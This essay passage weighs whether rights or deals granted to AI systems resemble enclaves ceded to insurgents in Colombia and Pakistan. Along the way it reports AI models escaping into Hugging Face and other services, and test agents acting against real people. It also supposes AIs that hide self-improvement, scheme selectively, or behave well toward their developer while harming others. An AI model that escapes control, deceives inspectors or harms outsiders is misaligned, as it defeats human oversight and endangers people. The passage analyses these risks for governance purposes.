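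Such improvements may come quickly. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, summarises a letter that AISI sent to Britain's prime minister in November. According to the letter, Anthropic reports that AI leads 26 percent of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. METR, an independent testing organisation, estimates that AI has roughly doubled the speed at which models improve. Those gains came from companies with enormous amounts of hardware, so an AI in a small enclave would probably improve much more slowly.

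Salib and Goldstein accept that rights could make the danger worse, but only if an AI of moderate power used them to become so strong that it no longer feared a conflict or gained from trade. They would forbid AIs from investing in weapons or political influence, and from improving themselves without human oversight. Enforcing any of these rules requires inspecting how the AI uses its computing power. If people have promised not to inspect this, the limit on growth depends on the AI's honesty.

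### Effects outside the boundary

Enclave boundaries did little to contain harm in Colombia or Pakistan, and a data centre's walls do even less if its machines are connected to the internet. Fortune reports that the OpenAI models that escaped in July entered the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, and four other services. In AISI's incident, agents given internet access for a test took sustained action against real people. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories then moved quickly to lock down their systems, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up.

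Neither incident involved a bargain, so they aren't evidence of how an AI would treat one. But they show that the terms of a grant would have to cover what the AI did outside the protected hardware. Disconnecting the hardware would remove much of the danger but also prevent most of the trade that Salib and Goldstein hope for.

Militants in North Waziristan spared Pakistan's army but fought in Afghanistan, which suggests a further risk. In return for protected computing power, an AI could similarly behave well towards the company that runs it while harming other people. The company would have little reason to look for that harm if it saw none to its own systems.

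### Who can bind whom

A company's promise lasts only as long as its management and the law allow. Under current law, AI systems are property, so the owner can take back whatever it has given them. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, reported that American lawmakers were stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. Such a law could override any private promise to leave a machine running.

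A foundation with its own money and trustees is harder to undo than a presidential resolution, though Redwood Research acknowledges that legally binding the trustees to an AI's interests would be difficult. Walter wanted an outside guarantor to provide security. A foundation could partly fill that role for payments, but it could not protect the AI from a government that decided to shut it down.

It is unclear who would sign for the AI. The copies of a model start out identical, which might make them more cohesive than any guerrilla army. But by default a model keeps no memory of a negotiation, and Redwood Research can only suggest ways of teaching it about the deal afterwards, such as training it on documents describing what it agreed to. A deal with one model also does not bind the next one. A model might behave as a schemer in some settings and not in others, or accept a deal it could not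 carry out. Sufi Muhammad signed for fighters he did not command, and a developer might not discover a similar problem with an AI until much later.

### What the analogy supports

The record best supports small exchanges that both sides can complete quickly, such as the release of captured soldiers at Cartagena del Chairá. A developer could likewise reward an AI for reporting a security weakness that engineers can confirm that week. The developer would learn something about the AI, and the AI would learn whether people deliver the rewards they offer.

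The record is evidence against open-ended grants, especially ones that exclude inspection. It also suggests that a grant should come with penalties short of closure, which El Caguán did not have. Salib and Goldstein propose small penalties for small violations, set by how much a breach helped the AI gain power, because the immediate harm will often be zero.

Enclaves also show that each side needs protection in case the other changes its mind. An AI's reward has the same weakness as the Putumayo camp if it depends entirely on the goodwill of the next chief executive.

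### Why it may mislead

Governments ceded territory because the alternative was a war they were not winning. A company that can stop an AI in 35 seconds does not face that choice and can refuse to grant it anything. The comparison therefore fits only AIs that are too strong for people to control easily and too weak to take what they want. Salib and Goldstein argue that rights matter only for systems in this range. The FARC stayed in a comparable position for decades, which left time for a failed demilitarized zone, a long war and a second attempt at peace. An AI might pass through this range in months, and people might not know when it had entered it.

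The commanders of the groups that disarmed also had human reasons for doing so. They wanted to avoid prison, they could see that they were losing, and some wanted a career in politics. An AI may have no equivalent wishes. Redwood Research describes several kinds of AI that could be satisfied with few resources, such as one that cares about its own wellbeing or about animals, but nobody knows whether misaligned systems will have such goals. A dozen insurgencies are weak evidence about how an AI would behave when its developers cannot determine its motives.

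The analogy can also make bargaining look more dangerous than it is. El Caguán shows the danger of giving an opponent a place where it can gather strength unobserved. Money in escrow gives an AI no such place. It is much closer to a pension for fighters who have already handed in their weapons, so what happened in Colombia is a poor reason for a developer to refuse to offer it.
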